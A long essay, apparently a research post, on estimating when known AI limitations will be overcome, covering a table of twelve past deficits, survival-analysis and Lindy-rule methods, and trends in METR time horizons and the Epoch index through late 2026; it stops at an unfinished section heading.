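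Solving a famous open problem in mathematics is a demanding standard for new knowledge, and AI met it within 20 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. That day Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

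The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic.

How much credit AI deserves depends on the standard. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the science magazine *Quanta*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance to Claude with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI had released in October, most of which its system produced from a single prompt. If the standard forbids expert guidance, the Riemann proof does not meet it, but many of OpenAI's less famous results do. By either standard, "AI cannot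 produce new mathematics" is no longer a current deficit.

### Cars, robots and hostile inputs

Some optimistic forecasts have failed worse than the 90% one. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, among other things, was three to eight years away. Half a century later, language models discuss Shakespeare very well, but people still do nearly all car maintenance and housework, though robot vacuum cleaners handle one chore. Making the sandwich in Bouchard's example of nested planning would require a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen without stepping on a pet.

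Automated driving has gone further, though much later than its promoters promised. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither forecast came true. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and has since expanded to other cities. If the standard is a driverless taxi in one district, the deficit closed in 2020. But Waymo's cars still worked only within set service areas in November 2026, so the deficit remained open by the standard of driving wherever and whenever a licensed person could.

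Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to make a system fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Thirteen years later, there is still no general defence. Strong systems can be vulnerable too. KataGo plays Go better than any person, but researchers trained a program that was itself a weak player to beat it by steering it into positions it misjudged. According to a commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, Marcus and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited this attack in March 2023 as a reason to doubt that current methods would lead to AGI.

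In all of these slow cases, the standard depended on the system's worst performance, which a forecaster can check in advance. A car that handles 99% of junctions is unusable, and an attacker needs only one input that works. Several of the standards that systems met depended on their best performance. In the image bet, a model that drew a given scene correctly one time in five would have had an 89% chance of at least one success in ten pictures. A mathematician can likewise discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that passes the checker. Twelve cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and Winograd schemas, where every answer counted, are a partial exception. Even so, a deficit that counts as fixed after one success should get a different closure probability from one that requires success every time.

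Robots and cars are also held back because they learn and fail in the physical world. A developer can run a language model on a million practice problems overnight, but a robot would need much longer to make a million practice sandwiches, and a car's error on the road may kill someone. Simulation helps, but only as far as the simulated kitchen or street resembles a real one.

### What two surveys of limitations measured

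A dozen cases are only anecdotal evidence, but two recent surveys are much broader. For *LLLMs* (2025), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues started with nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. They filtered these by keyword and had a language model judge the remaining abstracts, which left 14,648 papers that discuss limitations of language models. They compared the model's judgements with people's on a sample of 445. Two methods of grouping the papers by topic gave broadly similar results.

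Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalization, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), bias and security. The mix of topics hardly changed over the period at language processing conferences, while preprints shifted towards security, hallucination and the control of models. The number of papers on limitations also grew faster than the number on language models overall, and by early 2025 more than 30% of language model papers were about limitations.

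The survey measures how much attention researchers give to each limitation, so it doesn't prove that reasoning is a stubborn deficit or that models are getting worse. Researchers may publish more papers on a limitation because it is getting worse, because it matters more now that many people use the models, or because they have found a way to make progress on it. Two papers on "reasoning" published three years apart may also concern different failures, and the first failure may have disappeared before the second paper came out.

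*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures into three kinds: fundamental failures, which come from the design or training of the models and affect many tasks; limitations in particular fields; and robustness problems, where a small change in wording turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For each failure, the paper reviews the suspected causes and attempted remedies.

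Language models' deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, was partly fixed. Sap and colleagues were among those who reported the deficit in 2022. In a typical test, the model must predict where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away. GPT-3 mostly failed such tests and GPT-4 still struggled, but GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard ones. They still made mistakes when the stories were changed slightly, and they did worse than people in longer conversations. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results show that the deficit outlasted several generations of models but don't show whether it persists today.

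Song and colleagues also report that cognitive biases that developers have reduced in one setting often reappear in another. This supports the critics, but again without dates. Neither survey measures how long each limitation lasted, which forecasters need to know to estimate when a deficit will be fixed. To measure this, someone would have to start from the first report of each limitation, set a standard for counting it as fixed, and run the same test on every major model released since. Kostikova and colleagues have released a list of papers that would be a good place to start, because they did not assemble it with any outcome in mind.

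### Twelve cases

Without such a study, the table lists what is known about the cases that meet the four conditions. Where the critic set no exact standard, the table supplies one. For Winograd schemas, for example, it uses 90%, the level at which researchers declared the test beaten, although Levesque had wanted something close to 100%.

| Ability and standard | Who named or forecast it, and when | Position in December 2026 | Route |
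|---|---|---|---|
| General physical work, such as greasing a car | Minsky, 1970s (forecast within eight years) | Open | None yet |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | Levesque, 2010 | Closed November 2019 | Scaling and modest research |
| Resisting adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Open | None yet |
| Driving wherever a person can | Musk, 2016 (forecast for 2017) | Open, though driverless taxis have run in limited areas since 2020 | None yet |
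| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 85% at any cost | Chollet, 2019 | Closed December 2024 | Modest research and scaling |
| Nine everyday prompts that GPT-2 failed | Marcus, January 2020 | Closed March 2023 | Scaling and modest research |
| Three of five composed pictures | Vitor, June 2022 | Closed between December 2024 and June 2025 | Scaling and modest research |
| Theory of mind, including reworded tests | Sap and colleagues, 2022 | Partly closed: standard tests by 2024, reworded ones open when last surveyed | Scaling and modest research |
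| Obfuscated Blocksworld, 50% | Valmeekam and colleagues, before June 2024 | Closed September 2024 | Modest research and scaling |
| Arithmetic with an irrelevant clause | Mirzadeh and colleagues, October 2024 | Probably never a real deficit | Artefact of the test |
| New knowledge: a famous open problem in mathematics | Carlini, March 2025 | Closed by November 2026 | Scaling and modest research, with expert guidance |
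| Composed pictures in which failures are hard to find | Marcus, July 2025 | Not yet decided; forecast runs to the end of 2027 | None yet |

Six of the twelve deficits closed, four are open or undecided, one closed in part, and one was probably an artefact. The route entries are rough. None of the six needed an entirely new kind of system after the critic named the deficit, unless one counts the large pre-trained language model, which arrived after Levesque proposed his test and before systems beat it.

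The tally depends heavily on the standard chosen for each deficit. There would be seven closures if the driving entry required only a driverless taxi in one district, and there might be five if the Winograd schema entry required common sense in general. Estimating the chance of closure per year from these dates takes more care than counting rows, particularly because we don't yet know how long the open cases will last.

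### Patched examples or a fixed weakness?

The critics' best answer to a list of fixed deficits is that developers repaired the examples but not the underlying weakness. Marcus argued this in 2022, conceding that specific errors had disappeared but insisting that the general problems remained. The cases support these two claims to different degrees.

Earlier exposure to the examples is at most a partial explanation for the systems' results. It partly explains the results on Winograd schemas, since the best systems were trained on very similar problems. For the pictures it is mostly wrong, on Marcus's own evidence. When he asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene much like those in the bet but not one of them, it drew the scene correctly. Exposure cannot explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because no correct proof existed for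 the system to memorise.

The other claim, that the systems still fail on new examples of the same general kind, has a better record. Performance on the full set of GPT-3 prompts improved by only five percentage points in two years, while performance on the selected failures appeared to improve enormously. GPT-4o drew the nightclub but failed on the five-legged dog. The theory-of-mind results follow the same pattern.

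But a weakness can shrink even while people keep finding new examples of it. DALL-E 2 failed on scenes with two or three parts, while GPT-4o failed on scenes with five characters, most of them with the wrong number of limbs, heads or wheels. Similarly, a person who could once lift 20 kilograms and can now lift 60 has become stronger, even though they still fail at 100.

Critics can fairly write harder tests. The psychologist Steven Pinker, defending Marcus and Davis, points out that scientists normally develop more sensitive instruments as they learn about a phenomenon. But a forecast about "the general weakness" needs a fixed standard like any other. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reasonably suggests that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark of those problems that the models keep failing.

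The time a critic needs to find a failure could also serve as a standard. In 2022 Marcus expected to need at most a day to find one in GPT-4, and in 2025 he found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour. His forecast for the end of 2027 is nearly a proper forecasting question. It still lacks a set number of failures, a time limit, a rule that the prompts be new, and a judge both sides accept.

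## Turning the record into a yearly rate

The *hazard rate* of a deficit is the chance per year that it will close, given that it is still open. A forecaster can use this rate to calculate the probability of closure by any date. If the rate stays constant at h, the probability that a deficit is still open after t years is e^(−ht), and the probability that it has closed is 1 − e^(−ht). A rate of 10% a year gives a 39% chance of closure within five years, not 50%, because each year's 10% applies only to deficits that are still open.

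The record doesn't give a yearly rate directly, because some of the deficits in it are still open. If critics named a deficit eight years ago and it is still open, it will last more than eight years, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call this a *censored case*. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and their methods work for deficits too.

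### Counting the cases that are still open

In an invented sample of ten deficits, six closed after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, and four are still open after 2, 5, 8 and 12 years.

Calculating the rate from only the six deficits that closed leaves out the ones that are hardest to fix. Those six were open for 18 years in total, so the rate would be 6/18, or one-third per year, which implies an 81% chance of closure within five years. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting how long patients will survive, warns that discarding censored cases (here, the deficits still open) can bias a model.

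A better estimate counts all the time that the ten deficits spent open. The cases still open add 27 years, for a total of 45 deficit-years. Six closures in 45 years is a rate of about 13% a year, which implies about a 49% chance of closure within five years.

That calculation assumes that a deficit in its first year is as likely to close as one in its tenth. The Kaplan-Meier method does not need this assumption. Whenever a deficit closes, the forecaster works out what share of the deficits still under observation stayed open, and multiplies these shares together.

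| Years since naming | Under observation | Closed | Share that stayed open | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 47% |

The number of deficits under observation falls from nine to six after the second year because two closed and another had been open for only two years when the record ended. No deficit closed in the fifth year, so the estimated chance of closure within five years stays at 53%.

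The difference between 49% and 53% is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. With only six closures, the 95% confidence interval for the constant rate is about 5% to 29% a year, which implies a 22% to 77% chance of closure within five years.

Both methods also require the censored cases to have the same prospects as the others, as the medical tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains. This is reasonable if a case is censored only because the record stops today, but less so if researchers stop testing a deficit because they have lost hope of fixing it or lost interest in it.

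Excluding the arithmetic artefact leaves eleven real cases. Six of them closed in roughly 98 deficit-years, if we count obfuscated Blocksworld from June 2024 and theory of mind only up to the models of 2024. A constant rate then gives about a 26% chance that a deficit closes within five years. But half of those deficit-years come from one case, Minsky's forecast of a machine that could grease a car, and without it the chance is 46%. Removing that case changes the Kaplan-Meier estimate much less, from 42% to 48%, because its five-year figure is the same whether a deficit has been open for ten years or fifty.

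Even 42% is less reliable than it looks, because the cases are not independent. Two related OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3, closed two of the six, and they appeared within about three months of each other.

### Which deficits get onto the list

The rate also depends on how the cases were found. A list drawn from memory contains too many deficits that were fixed quickly, because people retell predictions about AI's limits that turned out to be wrong. A list of what AI cannot do today has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every deficit that researchers have already fixed. The deficits that remain are harder on average than the ones critics originally named.

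The mathematician Paul Erdős's problems are an example of this sorting. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". By August 2026 the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. An estimate of the original set's difficulty will be too high if it uses only the open problems and too low if it uses only the solved ones.

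Such lists can also be out of date. At Christmas 2025, two AI enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved Problem 333, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The following month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported solving four problems marked "open" and finding forgotten solutions to nine more, which had been solved years before the list showed it. Records of AI deficits probably contain similar errors, because critics may keep citing a failure that nobody has retested.

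Even with better record-keeping, a yearly rate can also go out of date quickly. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved", some of them only because someone had found or checked an old proof. Humans did almost all of that work. The first verified solution by a language model that Quanta describes came in January 2026, and in May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A rate measured up to August 2025 would therefore have been accurate for that period but soon out of date.

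### When age is the only evidence

Sometimes a forecaster has no list of similar cases and knows only how long a deficit has been open. The astrophysicist Gott (1993) proposed a rule for this situation in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He started from the idea that an observer should not expect the moment of observation to be special.

Suppose a deficit has been open for a years and will last T years in total. If today is a random moment in that span, the fraction already past, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The deficit closes within the next t years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), so:

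P(closed within t years) = t/(a + t)

A deficit that has been open for ten years therefore has an even chance of closing in the next ten and a one-in-three chance of closing in the next five. People often call this the Lindy rule, after a New York delicatessen where comedians supposedly discussed how long each other's careers would last.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reaches the same formula without treating today as a random moment. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that before the clock starts every rate from zero to some high maximum seems equally likely. Each year without closure is evidence against the high rates, since a deficit with a high rate would probably have closed by now. After *a* years, averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives almost exactly *a*/(*a* + *t*) for the chance that the deficit stays open for another *t* years. This chance rises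 with *a* because the forecaster has learned that the deficit was probably hard all along, not because it has become harder.

Scott Alexander used this rule to get the 25% in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms. The transformer was then nine years old, so a = 9 and the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/12. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25% after a little more than five years. Alexander then argues that the growing number of researchers should bring the next advance sooner, and calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

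The essay's list of discoveries also supports a lower estimate. It dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, to 1967. If deep learning and the transformer are the only advances since then at least as large as the transformer, there have been two in 59 years, which implies about a 10% chance of another within three years. The Lindy rule uses only the time since the last success, so it leaves out the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Alexander could fairly reply that far fewer people worked on neural networks in 1980 than do now. The choice between 10% and 25% depends on how much weight the early decades deserve, which the rule can't settle.

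The rule also dates only the advance, not what people build with it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time because the laboratories already own the computers. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

### Laplace's rule and the problem of the first year

An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives similar answers. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen on each of the past n days. His rule of succession gives a deficit that has stayed open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of closing in the next year. Over the next t years, the chance is t/(n + 1 + t), which is the Lindy rule with one year added to the age. For Alexander's nine years, it gives 23% instead of 25%.

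*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out that Laplace's rule can give different answers for the same record, depending on how long a trial is. If a region has had no earthquake for a decade and one trial is a decade, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If one trial is a year, the chance is 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, which is what the Lindy rule gives.

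The more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before anyone has tried anything. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the researchers who founded the field of AI in 1956 would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The Lindy rule has the same fault, since it would give a deficit that a critic named last month a 98% chance of closing within five years. So Sevilla and Erdil advise against using their version when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

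Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, offers a repair. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, from knowledge of similar projects, and then lowers it as the years of failure accumulate. After a years of failure, the chance of success within the next t years is:

t/(a + N − 1 + t)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule. A larger N has the same effect as adding years to the deficit's age, because it means the forecaster was already sceptical before the first failure. Davidson preferred N = 300 for AGI. Counting in calendar years, he got about a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

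The repair also makes the starting date less important. With Laplace's 50%, moving the start of serious effort from 1800 to 2000 raises Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With N = 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. But the answer now depends mostly on N, and Davidson thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable.

### How well the Lindy rule performs

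Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. He reports in *Space Longevity* that about 94.6% of them left office within the rule's 95% confidence range, with one case still undecided. Ord describes a similar success with 44 Broadway plays.

These results are less impressive than they sound because the range is so wide, from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times that age. For a deficit that has been open for six years, that means between two months and 234 years. According to the New York Times, a journalist asked Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott was 95% confident that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077.

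The White Sox won in 2005, so the forecast was correct. But someone who knew only that about thirty teams compete for one title a year could have guessed a one-in-thirty chance each season. That guess gives even odds of a win within about 20 years, while Gott's rule gives even odds of a win within 79 years.

Ord explains how a rule can pass such tests and still predict poorly. Suppose someone used it every year to predict how much longer each person would live. A 10-year-old would be given ten more years and an 80-year-old eighty more. Half of all these predictions would be too low and half too high, as the rule implies, but most would be badly wrong. Ord concludes that the estimate may be the best available when age is the only relevant information, but that other methods become better by comparison as a forecaster learns more about how long similar things last.

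The Lindy rule can be far off for mathematical conjectures. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied the Kaplan-Meier method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The results fit a constant hazard rate closely, with half of the conjectures still unresolved after 117 years. That is a 3% chance of resolution in any five years, whatever the conjecture's age, while the Lindy rule gives 33% for a ten-year-old conjecture. Bergal warns that people may forget old unsolved conjectures, and that especially hard ones may be more famous, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The data also end in 2020, before AI systems began to solve famous problems.

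Past AI deficits allow a much smaller test. Seven of them were clearly still open two years after someone named them, and the rule gives each an even chance of closing by the fourth year. Two closed by then, and one of the other five closed by the eighth year. Seven coin tosses would produce two heads or fewer about 23% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the rule is too optimistic.

### Counting from 1989, from 2020, or in research effort

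Even a sound rule requires choosing a start date for the deficit. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned when it trains on something new. This is a central obstacle to continual learning. If we count from 1989, the deficit has been open for 37 years, and the Lindy rule gives a 5/42 chance, or about 12%, that it will be closed within five years. But hardly anyone in 1989 was trying to make a chatbot learn during use. If we count from 2020, when GPT-3 became the first language model that could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, the deficit is six years old and the chance is 5/11, or about 45%.

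Davidson's repair narrows this gap. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for past AI deficits implies a rate of about 11% a year, so N = 10 is a reasonable choice. The chance of a fix within five years is then about 10% if the count starts in 1989 and 25% if it starts in 2020.

Another approach is to measure age in research effort, since a year of work by ten people should not count as much as a year of work by ten thousand. Gott's argument works the same way with effort in place of time: the chance of closure is the new effort divided by the old and new effort together. If the total effort so far doubles every d years, it will be 2^(m/d) times as large in m years, and the formula becomes:

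P(closed within m years) = 1 − 2^(−m/d)

The result no longer depends on the deficit's age because, when effort grows this fast, most of it is recent and the early years barely affect the total. Similarly, Ord finds that the Lindy effect persists even if the hazard rate rises steadily, but disappears if the rate rises exponentially. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar reasoning to the people who wonder when AGI will come. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival.

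Davidson based the growth rate on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had risen by an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. At that rate, total effort doubles every 6.4 years, and the chance of closure within five years is 42%. Starting the count in 1956 instead of 1989 changes that chance by less than one percentage point. Starting in 2020 raises it to 60%, because a total that began so recently is still doubling much faster than every 6.4 years. Other sources available to Davidson put growth between 3% and 21% a year, which would mean a chance of 14% to 61%. Effort on a particular deficit could grow at yet another rate.

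The formula should still make a forecaster uneasy, because it gives a 50% chance of success with every doubling of effort. At 11.4% growth, effort has doubled nearly six times since 1989. If each doubling had an even chance of fixing the deficit, the deficit would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting this long. One such survivor among many deficits wouldn't be surprising, but its survival suggests that this deficit is harder to fix than the formula implies.

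Davidson avoids this by treating each 1% increase in total effort as one trial with an unknown chance of success. This assumes that each such increase brings similar progress and that nobody knows the required effort to within a factor of ten. If effort grows steadily, every year has the same number of trials, and the Lindy rule again gives about 12% for the 1989 deficit. A forecaster with no other information could treat 12% and 42% as the rough ends of a range.

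### Choosing the reference class

The estimated chance of closure within five years is 42% based on the eleven AI deficits and 3% based on Bergal's conjectures. Continual learning is both a named AI deficit and an open research problem that able people have failed to solve for decades. Which set of past cases should a forecaster use?

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this affects all the main accounts of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. Many philosophers have regarded it as a problem only for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. If Hájek is right, calling the 42% a judgement instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the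 problem, because the judgement still depends on which comparisons seemed relevant to the forecaster.

A forum post, *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, warns that forecasters can almost always choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. An optimist can compare continual learning with image composition, which took about three years to fix, while a sceptic can compare it with adversarial examples, which have lasted for thirteen. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot resolve it for a single case.

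A reference class is too broad if the forecaster already knows something about the new case that separates quick closures from slow ones within the class. Among the eleven past AI deficits, those judged by worst-case performance tended to stay open, while those that a single success could resolve tended to close quickly. A forecaster who knows which kind of standard applies to continual learning should not use the average for all eleven.

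Another bad sign is an answer that depends on a single member, as the constant-rate estimate did with Minsky's forecast. It is also a bad sign if two people would draw up different lists from the same description. "Hard problems in computer science" fails this check because people tend to decide how hard a problem was after they see how long it took. "Abilities that a published paper reported missing from language models in 2022, with a test" would pass.

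Narrowing the class leaves fewer cases, which makes the rate less certain. For AGI, Davidson used four classes rather than looking for one perfect class. They included mathematical conjectures and the ambitious goals of whole scientific fields, and he gave more weight to those he found more relevant. He admits that the list of scientific goals favours fields that succeeded, so he lowered his estimate.

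The weights should also change as a deficit stays open. If a forecaster thinks a newly named deficit is equally likely to behave like a past AI deficit or like a mathematical conjecture, the chance of a fix within five years is the average of 42% and 3%, or about 23%. If the deficit is still open six years later, conjectures become the better comparison, because nearly all of them stay open that long, while only about half of AI deficits would at a constant fix rate of 11% a year. The weight on conjectures rises from 50% to about 65%, and the chance of a fix in the next five years falls to about 17%.

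## What trends say about closure by scaling

Yearly closure rates depend only on dates, so they yield the same odds for two deficits of the same age, even if scores on one have been stuck at 5% for years and scores on the other have just risen from 20% to 50%. A forecaster can improve the estimate for the second deficit by extrapolating its scores.

### Extrapolating in log-odds

Suppose the best system scored 20% on a test a year ago and scores 50% today. A straight line adds 30 points a year, which gives 80% next year and an impossible 110% the year after. Forecasters avoid this by working with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), and taking their natural logarithm:

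log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means even odds, so the odds quadrupled in a year and the log-odds rose by 1.39. If the odds keep quadrupling each year, the score will be 80% next year (4 to 1) and 94% the year after (16 to 1).

The curve flattens near the top because a test usually contains a few very easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A system that improves steadily will gain points fastest in the middle of the curve. Exam designers make a similar assumption when they model a pupil's log-odds of answering a question correctly as the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty.

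Estimating the probability of closure requires both a central forecast and its likely error. If the standard is 80% and the central forecast for next year is also 80%, the chance of closure by then is only about 50%. A standard of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, while the forecasts are 1.39 for next year and 2.77 for the year after. If such forecasts typically miss by one unit of log-odds after one year and two units after two, a normal distribution gives a 21% chance of meeting the 90% standard next year and a 61% chance the year after.

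### When the line breaks

Faulty questions put a ceiling on the score. If a test's answer key is wrong for 10% of its questions, a flawless system will score about 90%, and a forecast of 94% cannot come true. Guessing also creates a floor. On a test with two choices per question, a score of 50% shows no ability, so the forecaster should first rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0% and the ceiling as 100%.

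Contamination is harder to correct for, because leaked questions make scores rise faster than ability, and extrapolating from those scores carries the error into the forecast. Developers can also distort a trend without seeing any of the questions. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a widely followed test of AI agents had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models. Many were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which developers already train for because customers want them. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's result. The essay does not accuse developers of cheating, but progress on the tasks they concentrate on is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

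A change in investment can also alter the trend, since scores depend on computing power and research rather than on time itself. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models suggest that using about 100 times as much computing per answer raises the score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four. At that rate, a developer whose model scores 50% would reach 80% in a year if it increased computing tenfold, but only about 60% if it doubled it.

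The same charts suggest that using reinforcement learning to raise a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much of it. Developers can afford such an increase while reinforcement learning is a tiny part of the training cost, but not once it is most of the cost. So to judge whether scaling alone will close a deficit, a forecaster should plot scores against computing power for models that one developer built with similar methods. A plot against release dates also includes the effects of new research and better scaffolding.

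### How small gains add up over many steps

Some standards count only complete successes. If a task has 15 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95^15, or 46%.

| Success per step | Success over 15 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 86% | 37% |
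| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A modest-looking improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% per step, turns a system that usually fails at a 15-step task into one that usually succeeds. An observer who sees only finished tasks may mistake this for a new ability. Optimists can also overrate a demonstration, since a system that is 95% reliable at each step will almost always fail at a 100-step job.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives some support to this account. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

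But compounding slips do not explain everything. If an agent made random slips at a constant rate, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about 32% as long as those it completed half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figure for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, which would imply 44 minutes at 80%, but the measured figure was 25 minutes.

The results for individual tasks are also inconsistent with purely random slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. So the model probably lacked particular skills that some tasks needed, and better reliability on the other steps would not have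 supplied them.

Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and fixes half of its errors, its effective reliability per step is 97.5%, and its chance of finishing 15 steps rises from 46% to 68%. A forecaster should therefore look for scores on single steps, or at least for partial credit, before concluding from repeated scores of zero that nothing is improving.

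### The general trends in late 2026

When a deficit has no test of its own, or has one with only a year of results, people often turn to measures of general progress, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index's best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and soon after found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

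The index rose faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but the change came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, reports that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Because these doublings happened at separate companies, they do not amount to a fourfold speedup at the leading edge. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's change was mostly the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR's rival explanation is that AI tools now speed up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this explanation rests on an estimated acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

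METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which raises yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold.

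By May 2026, the best systems were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The models kept improving exponentially on checkable tasks. They were weaker on judgement, and METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

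*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that shift moves a forecast date by only about five months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reported a more troublesome result. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

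The gap between the test and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in real work. If horizons in real work doubled every four months, as they do on the test, a gap that size would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

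### Faster-falling pretraining loss

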